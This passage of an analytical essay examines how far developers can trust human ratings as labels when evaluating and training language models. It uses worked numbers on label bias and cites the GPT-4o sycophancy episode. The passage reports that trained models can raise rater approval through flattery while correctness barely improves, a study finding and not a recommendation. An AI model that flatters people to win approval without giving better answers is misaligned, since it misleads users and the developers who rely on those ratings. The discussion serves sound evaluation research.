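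Adding x and y assumes that we can compare one person's gain with another's loss, and that the gain can offset the loss. Neth sets that problem aside. A developer who asks a second group to rate responses from the other person's point of view still has to choose how much weight to give those ratings.

### When an imperfect label is good enough

Every label a developer can collect is biased to some degree, but Neth acknowledges that proxies let people make decisions when the true value is too complicated to measure. Even clicks contain information; for example, OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

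Overruling people's ratings also means relying on someone else's view of what is good for them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that when a person's impulsive and considered selves disagree, the considered self is right. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as desirable. That is reasonable for the hypothetical dilemmas, where outside readers agreed that the user was in the wrong. It is less clearly reasonable for the live conversations, which deliberately used ambiguous conflicts.

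To compare two fixed policies, the labels only need to rank them correctly. The difference between their average labels is the difference in welfare plus the difference in bias. If a new model's greater accuracy raises welfare by 0.8 points and its extra flattery inflates ratings by at most 0.3, the developer can trust the ranking but not the size of the gap.

The case against relying on human judgements is strongest when they become a training target. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, wrote in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that including thumbs-up data at all is risky, because he doubts that anyone understands all the ways it can go wrong. If welfare W and the label's bias b were independent and normal, with variances of 1 and 0.25, selecting responses by their expected label would still be worthwhile, since 80% of any gain in ratings would be a gain in welfare. But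 a developer cannot assume that this share will stay the same during training. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, approval rose but correctness hardly did, so almost none of the gain in approval reflected better answers. Fifty careful judgements of the trained policy's responses, at $30 each, would cost $1,500 and could reveal a bias that large.
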